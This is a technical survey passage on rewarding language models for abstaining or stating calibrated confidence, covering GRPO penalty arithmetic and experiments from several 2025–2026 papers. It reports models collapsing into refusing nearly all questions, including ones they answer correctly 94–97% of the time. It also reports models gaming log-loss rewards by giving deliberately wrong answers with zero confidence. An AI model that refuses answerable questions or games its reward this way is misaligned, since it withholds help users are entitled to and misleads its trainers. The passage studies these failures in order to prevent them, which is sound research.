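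OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ranks the same five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Both sets of payoffs above fit this ranking, but only one ever makes hedging worthwhile. A developer who wants to train on the ranking therefore still has to choose the size of each payoff.

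The Model Spec's other guidance implies a middle band between abstaining and answering without a hedge. It recommends "I don't know" when the model has no leading guess, and phrases such as "I think" when it has a leading guess that has a decent chance of being wrong. It also recommends more explicit doubt when a mistake would do more harm, which amounts to setting a larger penalty for wrong answers.

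Good payoffs alone can't prevent a model from hedging every answer. Under the first set, a model that has a 75% chance of being right on each question, and can't tell which ones it is more likely to get right, does best by hedging all of them. The developer also needs a grader that recognizes hedges reliably. The training experiments below don't need one because they score only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

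### What a penalty changes during training

In an earlier example, a GRPO group of ten answers had six right, three wrong and one abstention. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the abstention and the wrong answers had the same advantage, −1.22. The table shows the advantages when a wrong answer loses 1 point.

| Group of ten | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 right, 3 wrong, 1 abstention | +0.78 | −0.33 | −1.44 |
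| 2 right, 7 wrong, 1 abstention | +1.86 | +0.62 | −0.62 |
| 0 right, 9 wrong, 1 abstention | none | +3.00 | −0.33 |

Training now discourages abstaining on questions the model usually gets right and encourages it on questions the model usually gets wrong. The effect reverses when the model gives right and wrong answers equally often, which matches the break-even threshold of 0.5. With a penalty of λ, it reverses when the model gives λ right answers for each wrong one.

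The update still depends on the model sometimes abstaining, because a group of ten wrong answers provides no learning signal. Developers usually deal with this by telling the model in the prompt that it may answer "I don't know".

### Training at different penalties

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used a method they call Reinforced Hesitation to train separate models at different values of λ. They chose training over prompting because, in their tests, stating a penalty in the prompt barely changed how often released models abstained.

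Their most controlled experiment used Knights and Knaves puzzles, where each character either always lies or always tells the truth and the solver must work out which. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 of these puzzles with a variant of GRPO. With no penalty, the model solved about 84% of new puzzles, got about 16% wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, leaving about 3% wrong. Compared with no penalty, that is roughly 6 fewer right answers and 13 fewer wrong ones per 100 puzzles. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on about a third of the puzzles and was right on more than 99% of those it answered. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether.

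The models trained with penalties of 1 to 10 abstained on about 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, which is clearly better than abstaining at random. However, a model might recognize harder puzzles from the question alone, because their logic is more complex, and learn which kinds of puzzle to decline without learning to spot flaws in its own solutions.

Some evidence suggests that the abstentions also depended on the particular attempt. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave the model trained with a penalty of 1 the same puzzle again, up to 64 times until it answered, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, with about 7% wrong and 0.5% still unanswered. The model could therefore solve many of the puzzles it had declined. Its "I don't know" often meant that one line of reasoning had failed, and users who took it as final would have missed those solutions.

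The separation was less clean on harder, more varied problems. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics and tested it on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The last two columns give scores per 100 problems, calculated from their results.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
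| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

With a penalty of 1, the model avoided about 5 errors per 100 problems and lost only 1 right answer. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 avoided another 3.5 errors but lost about 25 right answers, or about 7 for each error avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is. The most cautious of the three models scores best if an error loses 10 points and worst if it loses 1.

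The model may have chosen well even though it lost many right answers. With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 0.91, so the model should decline problems it would solve 80% or even 90% of the time. Compared with the model trained without a penalty, it gave up about 26 right answers through its 34 abstentions, which suggests that it would have solved roughly three-quarters of the problems it declined, well below the threshold. It got 2.75% of all the problems wrong, whereas the model trained without a penalty would have got about 7.5% wrong if it had declined the same number at random.

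Mohamadi and colleagues found the same pattern on medical questions, including a set they had not used in training.

### Errors avoided and right answers lost on factual questions

Factual questions are a harder test for abstention because more reasoning often can't make up for a missing fact. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two versions of each of two models on such questions. One version used a right-or-wrong reward that scored abstentions as errors. The other received +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They tested both versions on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four sets, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

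| Model | Right, right-or-wrong reward → with penalty | Wrong, right-or-wrong reward → with penalty | Accuracy on questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 28.6% → 18.6% | 70.6% → 12.9% | 29% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 36.7% → 31.0% | 63.3% → 20.5% | 37% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 47.9% → 37.6% | 50.1% → 14.6% | 49% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 52.2% → 44.4% | 47.7% → 18.8% | 52% → 70% |

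The penalty prevented 3.4 to 7.5 errors for each right answer lost. Random abstention, as in Change B of the worked example, would have prevented only 0.9 to 2.5, because it removes right and wrong answers in proportion to how common they are. The models had therefore learned something about which of their answers were likely to be wrong.

The number of right answers lost depends on the baseline. Much of the difference in the table comes from training for accuracy alone, which taught the models to attempt every question and so added lucky guesses as well as errors. Compared with the models before this training, those trained with the penalty lost at most 4.1 percentage points of right answers, and Llama with retrieved documents gained 6.7.

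Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on abstentions. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, made "I don't know" the target response. For Qwen without documents, R-Tuning produced slightly fewer errors than the penalty (11.3% against 12.9%) but only about half as many right answers (9.8% against 18.6%). At a similar error rate, the model trained with the penalty was much better at choosing which questions to answer. This advantage probably comes partly from GRPO, which samples new answers throughout training and rewards the model for answering again when it usually succeeds.

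The models still answered too often on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Without documents, Qwen declined 91% of them but got 5.3% wrong and only 3.6% right. It was right on about 40% of the questions it answered, below the 50% at which this reward makes answering worthwhile. All four combinations of model and setting scored below zero on MuSiQue, so a model that always abstained would have done better. Averages over several datasets can hide such failures.

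### Varying the credit from question to question

A fixed reward gives every abstention the same credit, however hard the question is. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the credit using the model's own success rate. For each question, they calculate the share of attempted answers that were right, leaving out abstentions. If that share is p̂, the adjusted credit for abstaining is:

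Credit = 1 − 2p̂

An abstention earns +1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all of them succeeded.

Adding this credit directly to the reward lowers the advantage of the rare right answer on a hard question, because a positive credit raises the group's average reward. When Pan and colleagues tried this, average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. They therefore calculate the GRPO advantages with the usual rewards of +1, 0 and −1, then add the credit to the advantages of the abstentions. In the group above with two right answers, seven wrong ones and one abstention, p̂ is 0.22, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.62 to 1.18 and the other advantages stay the same.

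Pan and colleagues' method leaves the threshold at 0.5, although they present it as an improvement on a threshold fixed at that value. The added credit is positive when p̂ is below 0.5 and negative when it is above, just as the advantage of abstaining already was. The method therefore strengthens the existing incentives, most of all on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. To make the model more cautious overall, a developer would still have to change the penalty.

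The measured gains are correspondingly small. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 questions and tested on the datasets in AbstentionBench, many of which contain unanswerable questions. They scored abstention by F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions the model declined. Their method had a higher F1 than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, only slightly more than half, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% for the fixed reward. Each result comes from one training run, and the model that graded the responses agreed with human judgments only 82.3% of the time.

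The unchanged accuracy suggests that the extra credit rarely led the model to abstain when it would have answered correctly. The number of errors it prevented is less clear, because F1 measures whether the model declines questions that have no good answer. A model can improve on that without getting better at recognizing its own mistakes on ordinary questions.

In the same experiment, Pan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on pairs in which "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer on questions beyond the model's knowledge. On one dataset, the DPO model's accuracy was 69.6%, compared with more than 87% for the other methods, because it declined too many questions it could have answered. This is the expected risk when abstention is the preferred response in every pair.

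### Which side of the threshold

When a model declines mostly questions it would have got wrong, its abstentions carry information about correctness. But each abstention shows only that the model treats its chance of being right as below a single threshold. Suppose a model can tell that 50 of its answers are 95% likely to be right and another 50 are 55% likely. If it were trained perfectly with a penalty of 1, it would give all 100 answers, because both groups are above the 50% threshold, and a user couldn't tell which answers were less certain. A penalty of 3 would raise the threshold to 75%, so the model would decline the less certain half, even though its knowledge was the same.

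The remaining errors are also no easier to spot. Under these rewards, hedging doesn't change the credit for a right answer or the penalty for a wrong one, so the model has no incentive to mark answers that only just cleared the threshold.

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether a single model could adjust to different thresholds, as one might expect if it had learned a general estimate of its chance of being right. They trained it on mathematics with a penalty that varied from problem to problem and appeared in the prompt. As the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, the model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained throughout at the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties. Training with varying penalties seems to have taught the model one compromise level of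 caution, with only a weak response to the stated penalty.

Several models trained with different penalties for wrong answers can provide a more graded signal of confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to the most cautious model first and, if it abstained, to models trained with penalties of 5, 2 and 1 in turn. Together the models solved 88.5% of the problems, got 6.9% wrong and declined 4.6%. The most cautious model was right on 95.8% of the problems it answered. By subtraction, the other models together were right on about 86% of the problems they answered. Users can therefore judge roughly how far to trust an answer by which model gave it, but this requires training and running several models.

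## When penalties make a model stop answering

A penalty for wrong answers determines when answering is worthwhile, but a model trained with that penalty may not learn to answer only then. A weight update that discourages the model from answering one question can also discourage it from answering others. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can end up refusing almost every question this way, including those it would nearly always get right.

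### How hard questions affect easy ones

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4.5 and an abstention earns 0. The break-even threshold is 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 0.82. The training questions are a mix of hard and easy ones:

| Questions | Share of training | Chance of being right | Expected score of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80% | 25% | −3.125 |
| Easy | 20% | 95% | +0.725 |
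| All | 100% | 39% | −2.355 |

Answering every question averages −2.355 points per question. Refusing every question raises the average to 0, and the best policy, which answers only the easy questions, raises it to 0.145. Nearly all the possible improvement therefore comes from refusing more often rather than from choosing which questions to refuse.

Write v for the model's tendency to answer, so that it answers with probability σ(v). Training moves v in the direction that raises the expected score, at a rate that depends on:

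Change in expected score per unit of v = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × expected score of answering

If each question had its own v, training would raise v on the easy questions and lower it on the hard ones. Che and colleagues prove that such a model would learn roughly the right policy. If all the questions shared a single v, the hard ones would lower it about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones raised it, and the model would stop answering both kinds.

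The model that Che and colleagues analyze lies between these extremes. It has an internal signal, ranging from 0 to 1, of how likely its answer is to be right, and v is an offset shared by all questions plus a weight times that signal. Early in training, the offset falls quickly because most answers lose points, while the weight grows much more slowly. Because the signal can't exceed 1, only a large weight could make the model answer the easy questions again once the offset is very low.

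In this analysis, a model collapses into refusal only when three conditions hold. First, answering every question must lose points on average, which happens when average accuracy is below the break-even threshold. Second, the questions must share a bounded signal, so that changes for one question affect the rest. Third, the model must be able to abstain during training.

The first condition is necessary for collapse but not sufficient. Che and colleagues simulated a model that was 90% likely to be right on half its questions and 20% likely on the other half, for an average of 55%. With a penalty of 1, the threshold was 50% and the model did not collapse. Answering everything lost points at any penalty above about 1.2, but penalties of up to 3.5 caused no lasting collapse. With a penalty of 4.5 and a strong signal, the trained model answered no questions, although the best policy would have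 answered about 47% of them.

### Why the model gets stuck

One might expect the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model to prevent this. It is normally based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones. If all questions share one v, which starts at v₀, and β is the strength of the KL penalty, then:

Change in objective per unit of v = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × (average score of answering − β × (v − v₀))

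The reward and KL penalty terms are both multiplied by σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)), which approaches zero as the model answers less often. The table shows both terms for the questions above, with β at 0.001 and a starting model that answers 88% of the time.

| Probability of answering | Push towards refusing, from the reward | Pull towards answering, from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.0005 |
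| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00007 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 |

The training signal from the easy questions, which favors answering, shrinks by the same factor. A model that almost never answers has few chances to earn the reward for a right answer. If it answers once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of GRPO groups of eight contain only abstentions, and those groups produce no update.

The KL penalty is also too small to offset the gain from refusing. If the starting model answers 88% of the time, a model that never answers has a KL divergence from it of log(1 ÷ 0.12), or about 2.1. With a β of 0.001, the penalty is 0.002 points, while refusing everything gains about 2.1 points. Even a β of 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues consider typical, raises the penalty to only 0.11. Swapping the two models in the KL formula would make the penalty for total refusal infinite, but RLHF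 does not normally use that version.

Meanwhile, the training curve looks healthy because average reward rises from about −2.1 towards zero as the model stops making heavily penalized mistakes. Confident errors disappear, but so do right answers. To detect the problem, a developer has to measure how often the model answers questions it is known to get right.

### Five hundred questions the model could answer

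Che and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with a penalty of 4.5. To meet the first condition, they chose a mixture in which the model was right on 15–35% of its attempts for 80% of the training questions, and on at least 90% of its attempts for the other 20%. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one to begin an answer and one to refuse and end the response, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering without sampling.

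The researchers then tracked 500 held-out questions of the easier kind. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was no higher than 0.00002. When they forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

The researchers found the cause with a control that kept the same questions, random choices and KL penalty but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. Refusal had therefore spread from the hard questions, where it was sensible, to the easy ones, where it was not. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was zero in the collapsed models and 108 in the control, which matches the prediction that the learning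 signal disappears.

A single run with Qwen2.5-7B started from a more cautious model and eventually recovered:

| Model | Median probability of answering at the start | After 10 steps | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, penalty | 1.000 | 0.008 or less | 0.00002 or less |
| 1.5B, control | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7B, penalty | 0.555 | Near 0 | 1.0 |
| 7B, control | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

The 7B model's median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The theory allows for this recovery because the weight on the internal signal keeps growing slowly. But the recovery was incomplete, and the mean probability of answering was only 0.65 at the end. A developer who stopped after a few hundred steps would have seen only the collapse.

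This is good evidence that the mechanism can operate in a real language model, but weaker evidence of how often it does. Che and colleagues chose the mixture to produce the effect, both models came from one family, and the forced first token made refusal unusually easy to learn as a separate action. They did not test refusal in free text, which is how models normally refuse, sometimes after long reasoning. Their proofs also don't cover an ordinary transformer, in which answering and refusing share most of the weights.

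### Scoring confidence and abstaining later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer applies a confidence threshold for abstaining only when the model is in use. In their experiment, the model earned 2 points for a right answer, plus 1 minus the squared difference between its reported confidence and the outcome. The reward for correctness must be large enough that the model cannot gain by answering hard questions wrongly and reporting low confidence.

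Under this reward, every response provides a learning signal, even when confidence is very low. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same mixture three times. Coverage, the share of answers with confidence above the 0.82 threshold, rose from 0.47 to 0.78–0.81 on the easier questions. Accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. One run with the 7B model ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.05.

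These results show that the model kept answering, but they are weak evidence that it learned which answers were doubtful. If the accuracy and the Brier score cover the same questions, always reporting 69% confidence would have scored about 0.21, slightly better than the 1.5B model did. For the 7B model, always reporting 94% would have scored about 0.06, close to the actual result. Much of the improvement in the Brier score could therefore have come from higher accuracy and a better overall level of confidence, as in Change A of the worked example. Che and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would have helped to settle this.

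The confidence scores also came from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations, not from the model's written output. Stated confidence might respond differently to this training, particularly if it reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer more than the answer's correctness, as Kumaran found.

### How GRPO can erase the penalty

For the full-model experiments, Che and colleagues used a method that, unlike standard GRPO, does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. Dividing by it can change which answers the training encourages.

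Take a group of ten samples with one answer and nine abstentions. If the answer is right, it earns 1 point. The group average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so its advantage is (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.3 = +3. If the answer is wrong and the penalty is 4.5, the average is −0.45 and the standard deviation is 1.35, so its advantage is −3. A penalty of 9 doubles all three numbers and again gives −3. The size of the penalty has cancelled out, and the expected advantage of answering is:

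Expected advantage = 3 × p − 3 × (1 − p) = 3 × (2p − 1)

When answers are rare, the expected advantage of answering under GRPO is positive whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5. GRPO therefore behaves as if the penalty were 1, whatever value the developer chose. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right and the penalty is 4.5. Answering loses 0.65 points on average, but its expected advantage is +1.2, so training encourages it.

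The size of the penalty matters again when groups contain several answers. On questions between the two thresholds, training then discourages answering when answers are common and encourages it when they are rare. Che and colleagues calculate that the answer rate settles at a level roughly inversely proportional to the group size. Doubling the number of samples per question could therefore change how often the model answers these questions, even if the penalty stays the same. The researchers also ran experiments that trained only a small answer-or-refuse component on top of a frozen model, and confirmed that the penalty's size stopped mattering when answers were rare. The answer rate at which this happened fell by a factor of 3.79 when the group size rose from 64 to 256, close to the predicted factor of 4.

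Groups of two are the extreme case. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation in such a group leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. When one response answers and the other abstains, the normalized rewards show which did better but not by how much, so the threshold for answering is 0.5 at any answer rate.

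The division can also distort training on stated probabilities. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, with either the Brier score or a logarithmic score as the reward, and compared runs with and without the division. With the division, both scores became progressively worse, although accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the decline was in calibration, because the model's probabilities became too extreme. A developer who replaces penalties with confidence scores may therefore still need to change GRPO.

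The simplest change is to subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also attributes the difference in these methods' objectives to the standard deviation rather than to subtracting the average. DAPO discards groups in which every reward is the same and samples new ones. Che and colleagues show that this does not prevent the collapse. For the same number of sampled responses, the expected update from the reward is identical, because the discarded groups contributed nothing to it.

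Skipping the division restores the chosen penalty but doesn't remove the shared push towards refusal. The models in the 500-question experiment collapsed even though their training skipped the division.

### When accuracy rises fast enough

A model's accuracy can also improve during training, so a penalty that is too harsh at the start may become reasonable later. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study when this happens in time. They consider a reward that pays b for a response no program can check and r for an attempt that passes a check. If attempts succeed with probability p, their simplest prediction is that attempts survive when:

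p × r ÷ b > 1

The same condition can be applied to a penalty λ by adding λ to every score, which doesn't affect GRPO's comparisons. An abstention then earns λ, a right answer 1 + λ and a wrong answer 0, so the condition becomes p > λ ÷ (1 + λ). This is the break-even threshold again, but here p is the model's average accuracy before training, and the condition predicts whether the whole run will end in refusal. It matches the first condition for collapse in Che and colleagues' theory.

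Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with grade-school math problems, without dividing by the standard deviation. The starting model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so they predicted that the highest penalty it could tolerate was 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at four penalties:

| Penalty, relative to the predicted limit | Penalty | Accuracy needed to make answering worthwhile | Held-out problems answered |
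|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times | 0.59 | 37% | 97% and 99% (two runs) |
| 0.8 times | 1.88 | 65% | 97% |
| 1.25 times | 2.93 | 75% | 94% |
| 4 times | 9.38 | 90% | 1% or less (two runs) |

The model trained at 1.25 times the limit should have stopped answering if its accuracy had stayed at 70%. But its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed the required 75% within 40 steps, and it still answered 94% of the held-out problems at the end. Some of the rise in accuracy could have come from declining hard problems. However, accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in a run at the lowest penalty, where the model declined almost nothing, so much of the improvement probably came from the model getting better at the problems.

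At four times the limit, accuracy reached 77% and 80% in the two runs, below the required 90%. The models stopped answering between steps 40 and 80. They declined even problems the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, much as the model in the 500-question experiment declined questions it could answer.

In the successful run at 1.25 times the limit, the model declined harder problems more often: 11% of those the starting model had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and 1% of the others. But at the two lowest penalties, the models still answered most of the problems where their original accuracy was too low to justify answering. Within 100 steps, the penalty mostly determined whether the model answered nearly everything or nearly nothing.

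Further experiments support the idea that improvement rescues these runs. Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The model received a fixed reward for claiming that the conclusion follows, even without a proof. It was rewarded for saying that the conclusion does not follow only if it also correctly listed everything that does. On puzzles where the conclusion doesn't follow, the guaranteed reward went to an unhedged wrong answer, so a collapse led to more confident errors instead of more refusals.

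The researchers compared this reward with a lottery that rewarded the honest answer at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. The lottery had the same expected reward at the start, but improving did not raise it. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, all the lottery runs collapsed. Of the runs with the real check, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. The researchers did not run the lottery for abstention, so the explanation is less certain there.

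Puzzles with different right answers can also interfere with one another during training. In some of these puzzles the conclusion does follow, and training on them pushes the model towards saying that it follows in every puzzle. Honest answers then increase from the start only if p × r ÷ b exceeds 1 + κ, where κ is the strength of this extra push and p gives more weight to puzzles on which the model's verdict still varies. The push fades as the model settles on the right answer to the puzzles where the conclusion follows, so a run with p × r ÷ b just above 1 can get worse before it recovers. The math experiment had no questions that created this push, so κ was zero.

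Raising the reward for honest attempts also works only up to a point. In a similar experiment, models that reported a bug in a program had to give an input that made the program fail. When the reward was three times the break-even value, two models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. The large reward led them to report bugs in correct programs, much as the penalty for wrong answers led models to refuse more often.

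Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward and making it stricter once the model succeeds often enough. On a harder set of logic puzzles, models trained under the strict reward from the start gave the honest answer only 4–15% of the time at step 40 and 20–47% at the end. When an easier first phase had raised the success rate from 66% to 77%, they gave it at least 67% of the time throughout all three runs. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty and raise it later, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this.

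The schedule may help less when a model lacks the facts it needs. A penalty can also stop a model from answering before it has time to improve. In the confidence experiment of Che and colleagues, accuracy rose substantially over 8,000 steps, but with a penalty the same model stopped answering within ten steps.

A model that has collapsed into refusing or agreeing on every question may still distinguish the questions internally, so its uniform responses are poor evidence that it has lost this ability. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the starting model's activations to detect whether a puzzle's conclusion followed from its rules. They then applied the classifier unchanged to ten collapsed models, which almost always claimed that the conclusion followed. It still separated the puzzles where the conclusion followed from those where it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

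### Making needless refusals costly

Another way to prevent too many refusals is to penalize them on answerable questions. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. On unanswerable questions, saying "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 for correctly explaining what information was missing. They trained three versions of the model with different penalties for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question.

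| Penalty for a needless refusal | Answerable questions: right | Answerable questions: refused | Unanswerable questions: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Without the penalty, the model refused more than a third of the answerable questions, although refusing them earned nothing. Rewarding it for refusing unanswerable questions had apparently made it refuse answerable ones too. A penalty of 1 reduced needless refusals to 20.4% and raised the share of right answers by 11 points, but the model also refused fewer of the unanswerable questions.

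The extra refusals in the version without a penalty had little to do with whether its answers would have been right. That version was right on 72.3% of the answerable questions it attempted, and the version with a penalty of 1 was right on 71.9%. Per 100 questions, the version without a penalty gave about 11 fewer right answers and about 5 fewer wrong ones. This is similar to Change B in the worked example, where the model declined half its questions at random.

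With a penalty of 1, refusing an answerable question scores worse than answering it incorrectly. If a model can identify a question as answerable, it therefore always scores better by guessing, even if it has almost no chance of being right. The developer also needs to know in advance which questions are answerable.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead uses the model's own success rate to train models that search for information. It sets the base credit for refusing at 1 minus the estimated chance of a right answer. To prevent a collapse, it then adjusts that credit according to the refusal rate expected from the estimates for the whole batch of questions. Before the adjustment, the threshold for answering is again 0.5.

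### Why milder penalties have worked

Wei and colleagues' TruthRL and Pan and colleagues' adjusted credit for abstaining both succeeded with GRPO, and neither produced a model that refused everything. This is consistent with the theory because, as Che and colleagues point out, both methods used a penalty of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation imposes a penalty of 1 when answers are rare, so it leaves theirs unchanged.

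A penalty of 1 also makes the first condition for collapse harder to meet, because the condition holds only if the model gets fewer than half of its training questions right. Che and colleagues suggest that selected training questions or retrieved documents probably kept accuracy above half. This is plausible for Pan and colleagues' models, which got most of their test questions right.

This explanation is less convincing for TruthRL without retrieved documents, where even the models trained for accuracy alone got well under half of the test questions right. If the training questions were similarly hard, answering everything would have lost points on average. Yet the models trained with the penalty kept answering many questions. Their internal signal of which answers were doubtful may have been clearer than the theory assumes, or not bounded in the same way.

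The puzzle experiments of Mohamadi and colleagues also suggest that average accuracy alone does not determine when a model stops answering. The model trained with a penalty of 10 still answered most of the puzzles, even though that penalty put the threshold for answering above the accuracy of the model trained without a penalty. Training made the model stop answering only when the penalty was 20.

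## Rewards for accurate stated confidence

Che and colleagues propose training confidence first and leaving abstention for later. This requires a reward that depends on how well the model's confidence matches the outcome.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a version that most later work uses as a baseline, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

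Reward = y − (q − y)²

The reward is the usual reward for correctness minus the answer's Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 points and a wrong one loses 0.81.

### Why honest confidence scores best

Suppose the model's answer has probability p of being right. A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q², so:

Expected reward = p × (2q − q²) − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

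Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. Stating p therefore maximizes the expected reward, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If p is 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 points on average, while stating 95% earns 0.24. A model that states p earns p² on average, which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The average reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score. In the worked example of 100 questions, the original model, which writes "95%" after every answer, averages 0.24 points per question. Writing "60%" after every answer (Change A) raises this to 0.36, and separating doubtful answers from reliable ones (Change C) raises it to 0.495. Both general caution and discrimination therefore increase the reward, but general caution is easier to learn because one adjustment works for every answer.

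The same reward follows from the penalties for wrong answers discussed earlier. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) first stated a different confidence threshold t in each training prompt and set the penalty for errors according to that threshold. The model barely responded to the threshold, as Mohamadi and colleagues also found, and it refused too often even when errors carried no penalty.

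Wu and colleagues then took the threshold out of the prompt and had the model state q. For every t from 0 to 1, they counted the answer as given if q was at least t and as withheld otherwise. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which makes answering worthwhile only above t. Averaging over all thresholds gives:

Average reward = q × (2y − 1) + (q − q²) = y − (q − y)²

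Training with the RLCR reward amounts to penalizing errors at every confidence threshold at once, and the user can pick a threshold later.

### When a wrong answer pays better

Under a proper scoring rule, a model maximizes its expected score for a given answer by stating its actual probability of being right, but the model also chooses the answer. Suppose a developer replaces the squared error with log loss, another proper scoring rule. With stated confidence q, a right answer then earns 1 + log q and a wrong one earns log(1 − q). A model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns log 1 = 0.

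The table compares four rewards. The first three columns of figures give the expected reward for an honest attempt, and the last gives the reward for a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence.

| Reward | 30% likely to be right | 50% likely | 80% likely | Deliberate mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Correctness with log loss | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
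| Brier score alone, negated | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0 |

With log loss, a deliberate mistake gets a higher reward than a real attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. With twice the Brier score, that threshold is 50%. With the Brier score alone, a deliberate mistake gets a higher reward than any uncertain answer.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do exploit these incentives. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They first removed two paragraphs at random from each question, which made the question harder if those paragraphs contained the relevant facts.

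| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score or log loss alone | About 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the two rewards in the middle of the table, the model lost a larger share of its right answers on harder questions, as the theory predicts. Some of the trained models wrote "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Both rewards reduced accuracy to zero on a set of difficult math problems, but doubling the Brier term barely reduced accuracy on an easier math set. Log loss was also safe at a weight of about 0.19, where a deliberate mistake increases the expected reward only if the chance of being right is roughly 1% or less.

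RLCR passes this test narrowly. If correctness has weight α relative to the Brier term, then for a given stated confidence:

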